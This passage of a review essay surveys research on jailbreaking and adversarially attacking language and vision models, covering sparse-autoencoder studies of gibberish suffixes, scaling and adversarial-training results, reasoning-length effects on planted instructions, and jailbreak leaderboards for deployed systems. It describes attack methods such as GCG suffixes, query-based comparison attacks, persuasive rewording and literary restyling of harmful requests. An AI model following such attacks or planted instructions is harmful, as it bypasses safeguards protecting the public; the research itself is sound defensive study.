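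In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) tested whether attacks still work when a model has to rely on the features a sparse autoencoder extracts. They used six open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. In each, they replaced the activations at one middle layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which discards whatever the features miss. They then computed new adversarial suffixes on the altered models, so the search could adapt to the change. The median attack success rate was 19%, compared with 55% on the unaltered models.

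Suffixes computed on the ordinary model succeeded less often the more the autoencoder discarded. On Gemma-2-9B, they succeeded 77% of the time without an autoencoder, 21% when it kept about 310 features per token, and 1% when it kept 11. This could mean that suffixes work partly through activity that the extracted features miss, which would count against the view that they act only through familiar features. But optimised suffixes are delicate, and almost any disturbance might break them, as a little fine-tuning did in *Snare*. Testing a random disturbance of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

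The adapted suffixes still succeeded 19% of the time, so extracted features can evidently carry some attacks. Some of these suffixes also worked on the ordinary models. On Llama-3.1-8B, running the search for 1,500 steps instead of 500 raised their success rate on the ordinary version from 24% to 64%.

Saiyed and colleagues also found that suffixes computed on different models activated similar features. They measured similarity as the number of features two texts share divided by the number that either activates. The average was 0.36 between suffixes and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. If each text activates 100 features, two suffixes share about 53 of them, while a suffix and a random text share about 17. The researchers think this overlap explains why suffixes transfer between models. But a feature that responds to gibberish in general would also raise the overlap, even if it had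 nothing to do with refusal.

### Familiar features reached by unfamiliar routes

The studies of refusal and attention do not explain why the tokens in a gibberish attack attract so much attention. Refusal is a familiar feature, but the way the tokens affect it may be strange.

This reading is provisional. Researchers define the refusal direction using requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, so it has a human meaning by design, and suffixes that move activations along it may also cause other important changes. Ball and colleagues found that the shift unrelated to refusal also predicted success when they tested it alone, strongly on Llama 2 and barely on Vicuna, although it mattered much less once they controlled for the push along the refusal direction. On Llama 3.2, their three measures together left 81% of the variation unexplained. The rank correlation of 0.55 between attention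 share and success accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank.

The models were also small, with 1 to 13 billion parameters in Ball and colleagues' study and 2 billion in most of Ben-Tov and colleagues' work. A frontier model may refuse for more than one reason, or check the request again as it writes its reply, in which case crowding out the request at a few template tokens might not be enough. The prompt injection that Sonnet 4.5 flagged internally is one example of a frontier model under attack, but in that case the model had recognised the attack.

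Even if the reading is right, it is only weak evidence against the claim that networks use non-human features, because that claim is about which patterns in the input a network uses. An image classifier's output labeled "dog" can still depend on fragile patterns in the pixels, and so can features inside the network. Researchers name a feature after the ordinary inputs that activate it, but a feature that responds to pictures of elephants may be detecting their trunks, a pattern nobody can see, or both. This is especially clear in attacks on image descriptions, which search for pixels that produce the encoder's usual response to, for example, elephants, so the response has to look familiar and only the pixels can be strange.

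To test the claim inside the model, researchers would have to trace an attack from the input to the familiar feature and examine each step. If the intermediate features had no human description but helped the model on ordinary inputs, they would be the predicted non-human features. If they were recognisable features that each contributed a little, superposition would be the better explanation. Attribution graphs are the natural tool for this, but the graphs in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* matched the model only when they included error nodes. Part of the attack's path may therefore run through activity that no extracted feature describes.

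## Whether larger models are more robust

Researchers can't yet trace an attack all the way through a model, but they can also test the alien-features argument by observing how models behave. If the argument is right, models should stay vulnerable as they improve, whereas weaknesses caused by overfitting should fade.

"Scale" can refer to a model's parameter count, the amount of adversarial training, or how long the model reasons before it answers. It can also refer to how much computation an attacker uses to search for an attack. The prediction is mainly about larger models trained in the ordinary way, so results that combine model size with safety training are harder to interpret.

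### Language models of different sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested two families of open models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so differences between them come mostly from size. The Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on far more text.

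The researchers fine-tuned the models as classifiers on 20,000 examples of each of six tasks: spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB), choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless, checking whether two passwords match, and finding the longer of two words (WordLength). They ran the last two only on Pythia. A seventh test, StrongREJECT, measured whether an attack made the chat versions of Qwen2.5 answer harmful questions they had refused. An attack counted only if the model answered correctly without it, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not count as vulnerability.

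They used three attacks that each added tokens to the end of the text. The first tried up to 1,280 sets of ten random tokens. GCG, the gradient-guided search of Zou and colleagues, optimised ten tokens separately for each input. BEAST added 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step.

With GCG, the effect of size depended on the task. On IMDB, the median attack success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest Pythia model to under 20% on the largest. On spam, the rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On WordLength, larger models were no more robust. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, larger models seemed more robust on IMDB and the harmlessness task but not on spam.

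In these searches, GCG ran for only ten steps on IMDB and spam and two on WordLength, compared with 500 in the original work, because the researchers wanted to avoid success rates near 0% or 100%. A rate under 20% therefore means that the largest model usually withstood a brief search, and a longer search would succeed more often.

Success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation κ. If ρ is the success rate, the trend roughly followed

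ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b · κ^a,

where a and b depend on the model, task and attack. If a were 0.5, an attacker who spent 100 times as much would multiply the odds of success by 10, which would raise a success rate of 1% to about 9%. Larger Pythia models took more steps to attack, whereas Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Every step costs more on a larger model because the attacker has to run it, so a larger model can be more expensive to attack without being any harder to mislead.

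The one steady improvement was on StrongREJECT, where larger Qwen2.5 chat models were always more robust. These were also the only models in the study that had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from each example of it. The result therefore shows that size and safety training help together. (Strings computed on Qwen3-4B also succeeded less often on larger Qwen3 models, but that depends on how well attacks transfer as well as on robustness.)

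### Attack and defence as both grow

Howe and colleagues then gave the classifiers adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation, and they kept any initial advantage but did not extend it.

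The researchers estimated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. On a graph with both scales logarithmic, the slope was below 1 for every model size, which means that when the defender doubled their computation, the attacker could maintain that success rate by less than doubling theirs.

Suppose the exponent were 0.5. When the defender doubles training computation, the attacker needs only 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as much computation as before to keep succeeding 2% of the time. If the attacker also doubles their computation, the success rate rises. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times as much computation as at the start, while the attacker needs only 32 times as much to maintain the 2% success rate.

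Howe and colleagues still think that defenders might eventually overtake attackers, because the attacker's advantage was smaller on larger models. As a hypothetical example, suppose that breaking a small model once takes 0.1% of the compute used for its adversarial training, and that this share rises tenfold each time the model becomes ten times larger. Breaking a model 1,000 times larger would then take as much compute as its adversarial training. For defenders to catch up in practice, the real trend would have to continue well beyond the model sizes tested.

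Robustness would also have to hold for attacks the defender did not prepare for. When the researchers moved the adversarial tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning. Larger models seem to generalise further from the attacks they have seen, but only to fairly similar ones.

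### Adversarial training on images

Earlier results on images were less encouraging. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and measured their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The best accuracy grew in proportion to training computation raised to the power 0.01, so ten times the computation would multiply accuracy by about 1.02, for example from 60% to 61.4%.

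Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of network size and data. With high-quality training images, their formula for the loss under adversarial training was

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they become.

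They trained their best network on 500 million images, most of them generated by other models. It reached 73.71% accuracy under attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, about three percentage points above the previous record. The formula predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

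The researchers also asked whether people could do better than 90%. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network, and on average they got about 64% right. If they had recognised all the other attacked images, their accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The match may be partly luck, since the study had only three participants and used images computed against one network.

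The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning the original label no longer clearly fitted the picture. In 39% of these, most people made the same mistake as the network. On this evidence, some of the errors that remain after heavy adversarial training come from visible changes that also mislead people.

Results on larger photographs are more encouraging. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvXL, a 2024 project whose best network had about 1 billion parameters and was trained on about 5 billion examples. The network reached 71% accuracy on ImageNet under attack, more than ten points above earlier results. The perturbation budget was 4/255, half that of the CIFAR-10 tests, so the accuracies are not comparable. The gain suggests that larger networks and datasets can help considerably when the training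 includes attacks.

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in model size lowered attack success by about 13.4% on average, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only about 3.2%. However, the attacks consisted of corrupted, masked and restyled images rather than perturbations optimised to find a model's worst case, so these results may not carry over to adversarial examples in the usual sense.

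### An attack that uses the model's own judgement

An attacker can also exploit a model's greater ability. Zhang and colleagues developed an attack that needs no surrogate model and relies instead on the target model's ability to compare images. The attacker changes a random square of the picture, shows the model the old and new versions, and asks which is less likely to contain, say, a dog. If the model picks the new version, the attacker keeps the change and tries another.

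Asking a model for comparisons works better than asking it for a score. When the researchers asked a Qwen model how confident it was on a scale of 1 to 100, it nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, so its scores were too coarse to reveal small improvements.

They allowed 1,000 queries per image. The table compares this attack with their transfer attack, which used only perturbations computed on CLIP encoders. Both attacks were tested on the same 57 photographs with a perturbation budget of 32/255.

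| Model | Query-based attack | Transfer from CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 26.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 28.1% | 63.2% |

The smallest Qwen model always chose the first picture, even when the researchers swapped the two, so its answers gave the attacker no information. The transfer attack still misled it two times in three, so its low figure reflects an inability to compare pictures rather than robustness. The larger Qwen models compared pictures better, so their answers guided the attacker more reliably.

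This pattern does not hold everywhere. The attack's results on the two Llama models differ by only one photograph. The attack succeeded on 45.6% of images with Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, compared with 26.3% with Claude Opus 4 and 14.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7. It also worked less often on GPT-5 mini (35.1%) than on the older GPT-4o mini (50.8%).

The transfer results are more informative about the effect of size. Larger models in both open families were no more robust to perturbations computed on CLIP, and if anything slightly less. This may be because most of the extra parameters are in the language model, while the attack acts on the image encoder.

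Zhang and colleagues used the same method for jailbreaks, starting from suffixes written for each model and asking the model which of two prompts was more likely to get a reply beginning with "Sure". The attack worked on all 50 harmful requests with both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, but took an average of 32 queries on the smaller model and 15 on the larger. Its success rate was 40% on Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 100% on the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.5. Greater ability made some models easier to attack this way, but developers were evidently still able to make a later model more resistant.

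### Longer reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, became more robust when they reasoned for longer before answering. Neither had received adversarial training for the tasks. In the main tests, a model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, or the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

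One attack filled the passage with many worked examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a second language model to revise the passage after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. In many of these tests, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, though it sometimes rose first because a model needs some computation to work out seven times the answer. Instructions planted in a web page also mostly stopped working.

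Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules were open to interpretation. An attacker model that rephrased harmful requests usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Often it removed the sign of bad intent, for instance by turning a question about hiding a dangerous plan into a general one about online privacy. The researchers argue that answering such a question may not break the rules, so these are partly scoring failures.

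Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. This was harder when the model reasoned for longer, but they still succeeded at all five reasoning levels. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between (15.6 to 16.8).

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled how long each model reasoned by cutting it off at a limit or adding the word "Wait" when it stopped early. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, as in OpenAI's study.

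The benefit depends on the attacker not seeing the reasoning. If each reasoning token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful or secret, the chance that this happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is 1 in 10,000, that probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning itself, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. That figure overstates the danger, because a model may mention a planted instruction in its reasoning and then ignore it. A leaked password is a real failure wherever it appears, and robustness to that kind of leak fell by about 60% for the same model.

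More reasoning helps less against image attacks. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the most reasoning lowered attack success only from 46% to 39% in OpenAI's test on altered photographs. The M-Attack-V2 attack misled GPT-5 almost every time at every level of reasoning effort.

McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if a model already represents the altered picture reasonably well. They asked five models to classify the same 200 photographs, altered within a perturbation budget of 16/255, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. FARE-LLaVA had received light adversarial training, Delta2-LLaVA had received much more, and the other three had received none.

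| Model | Options | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 30 | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 30 | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 30 | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1,000 | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 1,000 | 27.0% | 27.5% |

Only the two adversarially trained models improved by a statistically significant amount. Their advantage is less clear-cut in the size of the gains, since FARE-LLaVA, which was adversarially trained, gained 9.5 points and LLaVA-1.5, which was not, gained 6.5. The two largest models gained the least, so size did not make up for the lack of adversarial training, although they also took a harder test with more options.

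Another of their experiments supports the same view. Thousands of tokens of reasoning did little to protect a 20-billion-parameter model from attack, but the same reasoning helped significantly after the researchers adversarially trained the model's image encoder.

Successful attacks also looked different. In one test, the researchers tried to make models call a football a cube. Noise that left the ball looking round was enough on ordinary LLaVA-1.5, but the attack on Delta2-LLaVA, at a budget of 64/255, had to give the ball a visibly boxy shape.

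### What size shows about non-human features

Size alone does not reliably make a model more robust. Larger models were more robust on some text tasks but not on others, and larger open vision-language models resisted transferred perturbations no better than smaller ones. Size helps more consistently when models are also trained against attacks, at least for attacks similar to those used in training.

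If useful non-human features were the main cause of vulnerability, we would expect larger models trained in the ordinary way to remain about as easy to attack, or to become easier, because they can pick up more of the faint signals in their data. The spam and transfer results fit this, but the large improvement on IMDB does not. Larger models also stayed vulnerable on WordLength, but non-human features are a less plausible explanation there because the correct answer follows from a rule that everyone understands, which leaves less room for hidden patterns that predict it.

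The effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy is more informative. A model that stops using fragile but useful features should lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues' best image network scored 93.68% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, while the best ordinary networks score close to 100%. Howe and colleagues' text classifiers, however, usually kept or improved their accuracy. Gibberish suffixes therefore probably exploit weaknesses that, like Nakkiran's bugs, a model can lose without giving up anything useful. The image result fits the claim of non-human features better, although superposition also predicts a loss of accuracy if a network has to drop features to become robust.

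The claim also suggests that vision models should be harder to attack if they process images more like people do. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models on 105 tests of similarity to human vision and task performance, and measured their robustness with AutoAttack. Across all the models, average similarity to human vision correlated only weakly with robustness.

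## Tests of deployed systems

Many of the experiments so far tested a model on its own. A commercial chatbot is a deployed system, meaning a model plus its developer's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists as safeguards refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. Of these, only refusal training changes the model itself.

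Suppose an attack makes a model write a harmful answer 40% of the time, and a separate filter blocks 95% of harmful answers. If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the attack, a tester who sees only the final replies would measure a success rate of 2%, even though the filter has not made the model itself more robust.

Safety filters complicate comparisons between open and closed models. For its safety index, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tested closed models through their developers' services and open models on local computers without safety classifiers. An attacker would encounter each kind of model this way, but a closed model may score better because of its filters.

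A model can refuse almost all direct harmful requests and still comply with most of them under attack. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% under attack. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested.

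### The cost of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on flagship systems from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The researchers built the attacks from 67 known techniques, which allow more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations largely at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500.

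Testing began with eight requests per area for each combination. Combinations that worked on at least half moved on to 24 new requests, and those that passed this second round moved on to the full set of 72.

| System | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
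| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, and finding no universal jailbreak does not mean that none exists. If 0.3% of all combinations worked on a system, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. With more than 100 million combinations, roughly 300,000 could work without any appearing in the sample.

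The scoring also made it hard for an attack to qualify. The automatic evaluators missed 23.6% of the replies that people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal.

Timm and colleagues also note that their costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so these figures are more useful for comparing systems than as actual prices. They tested ordinary chat but not agents, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They left out every attack that adapts to its target through repeated trials, including GCG, the suffix search of Zou and colleagues, because such searches cost much more. They note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended systems.

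The strongest results on the leaderboard are attributed to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. The leaderboard therefore shows that these two companies protect their systems better against known attacks in the areas tested, but it does not show how Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would behave without the outer layers.

Protection can also be specific to one type of threat. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks among the expert's attacks fell from 10 to 0 for biological threats, but stayed about the same or rose in the other four areas.

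### Capability and investment

Xander Davies leads similar tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compared two models released six months apart. The institute's team jailbroke the first in about 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours for the second. The team had still jailbroken every system it had tested.

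Davies credits this improvement more to targeted investment than to smarter models, citing separate classifiers and extra training against attacks. In a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, more capable models were only slightly more robust. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, explained about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This agrees with the scaling experiments, in which size alone did not reliably improve robustness.

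Jailbreaking one model took the team about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. General ability cannot explain the difference, because the model was the same in both cases. Its developer had put much more work into protecting it against biological misuse.

Time is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges, because it depends on the attackers' skill and what they already know. Attackers also improve, so defenders could be making progress even if the time stays the same from one year to the next.

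A system's resistance can also change within days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. They do not always do so, and one public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without changes.

### Adaptive attacks on Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) included attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Another language model wrote the attacks, which covered 7,826 harmful requests on subjects ranging from malware to insults and bad medical advice. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful. Franco first tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and added Claude Fable 5.1 some months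 later.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search guided by the replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The repeated-rewriting tests covered only part of the list, and a different part for each model, so that row is a rough comparison.

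Fable 5 did well partly because it often returned nothing. It gave a non-empty reply to 56.1% of the attempts in the two families that all three models faced, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, the branching search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. An empty reply could come from the model or from a filter around it, and the results do not show which.

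The difference in persuasion remained after the same adjustment, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. Fable 5.1 therefore seems easier to persuade than its predecessor, although Franco used a newer attacker model against it, which may have exaggerated the gap. Opus 4.8 would rank as the least robust of the three if the scoring rule required only one or two judges for a success.

The leaderboard, where Fable 5 had no universal jailbreaks, used a stricter definition of success than Franco did. Timm and colleagues required one attack to work on most requests about weapons or cyberattacks, while Franco counted every harmful answer on any subject. On cybersecurity requests, only 0.28% of the branching-search and persuasion attempts succeeded against Fable 5.

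The three models also had different weak points. For requests about phishing and ransomware, attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time against Opus 4.8 and almost never against the two Fable models. For requests about psychological manipulation, they succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1, far more often than against the other two. We would expect such differences if each round of safety training covered some subjects better than others.

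### Familiar requests in unfamiliar language

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests when the style changes. They had a language model rewrite requests from a standard safety test in five literary or scholarly styles without changing their aim. They sent each of 31 models a single message per request, without rewording it after a refusal.

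The original requests got harmful replies 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones 55.14%. The rate for rewritten requests ranged from 36.8% to 64.7% depending on the style. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate, at 16.7%, while OpenAI's were around 42% and those of several other developers were above 65%.

The success rates are not comparable with Franco's, because a success needed only two of three judges and a reply could count as unsafe just for engaging positively with the request. The increase between versions is more reliable, since the same judges scored both. Galisai and colleagues conclude that models refuse largely in response to the usual wording of harmful requests, rather than to what the user is trying to obtain.

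### Results on current systems

Newer systems are harder to break but still vulnerable. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November 2026, it was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%.

A low success rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker a good chance of succeeding. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and some requests are harder than others.

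In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, about 4,500 people made 5.7 million attack attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would very likely succeed at least once, but only 26% of participants ever did. Most of the successes must have come from people who were unusually skilled or persistent. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

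In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ordinary chatbots. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that investigators used common platforms to create viable attack plans. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), each of the four platforms produced one in under 12 hours. This is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find universal jailbreaks for Claude and GPT models, because a universal jailbreak must work on most requests and GAO needed only one plan from each platform.

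### What readable attacks reveal

These tests show that leading systems remain vulnerable, but most successful attacks use readable language. Franco describes the weakness as one of context, because changing the apparent purpose of a request works much better than encoding it. The failure of encoding does not show how well these systems would resist optimised suffixes, because an encoded request has a readable original and an optimised suffix does not.

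The results of Galisai and colleagues resemble the idea of a non-robust feature. Openly harmful wording is a good sign that a request is harmful, but an attacker can remove it without changing what the request is for. A model that relies on the wording therefore relies on a useful but fragile signal. People can also see that signal, so relying on it is not evidence of non-human features.

Low attack success rates are also weak evidence against non-human features, because a filter can stop a harmful answer without changing how the model represents the request. Filters built to detect weapons instructions are also not designed to block a false description of a harmless photograph, which may be part of why image attacks still work on systems that resist most jailbreaks.

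Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone attackers, terrorist groups and governments misused AI models, but they do not describe the methods used. Their list therefore cannot show whether an imperceptible image or a gibberish suffix has contributed to real harm. Such cases could be rare even if the models were highly vulnerable to both, because an attacker who can find a readable jailbreak for under $300 has little reason to compute an adversarial image or suffix.
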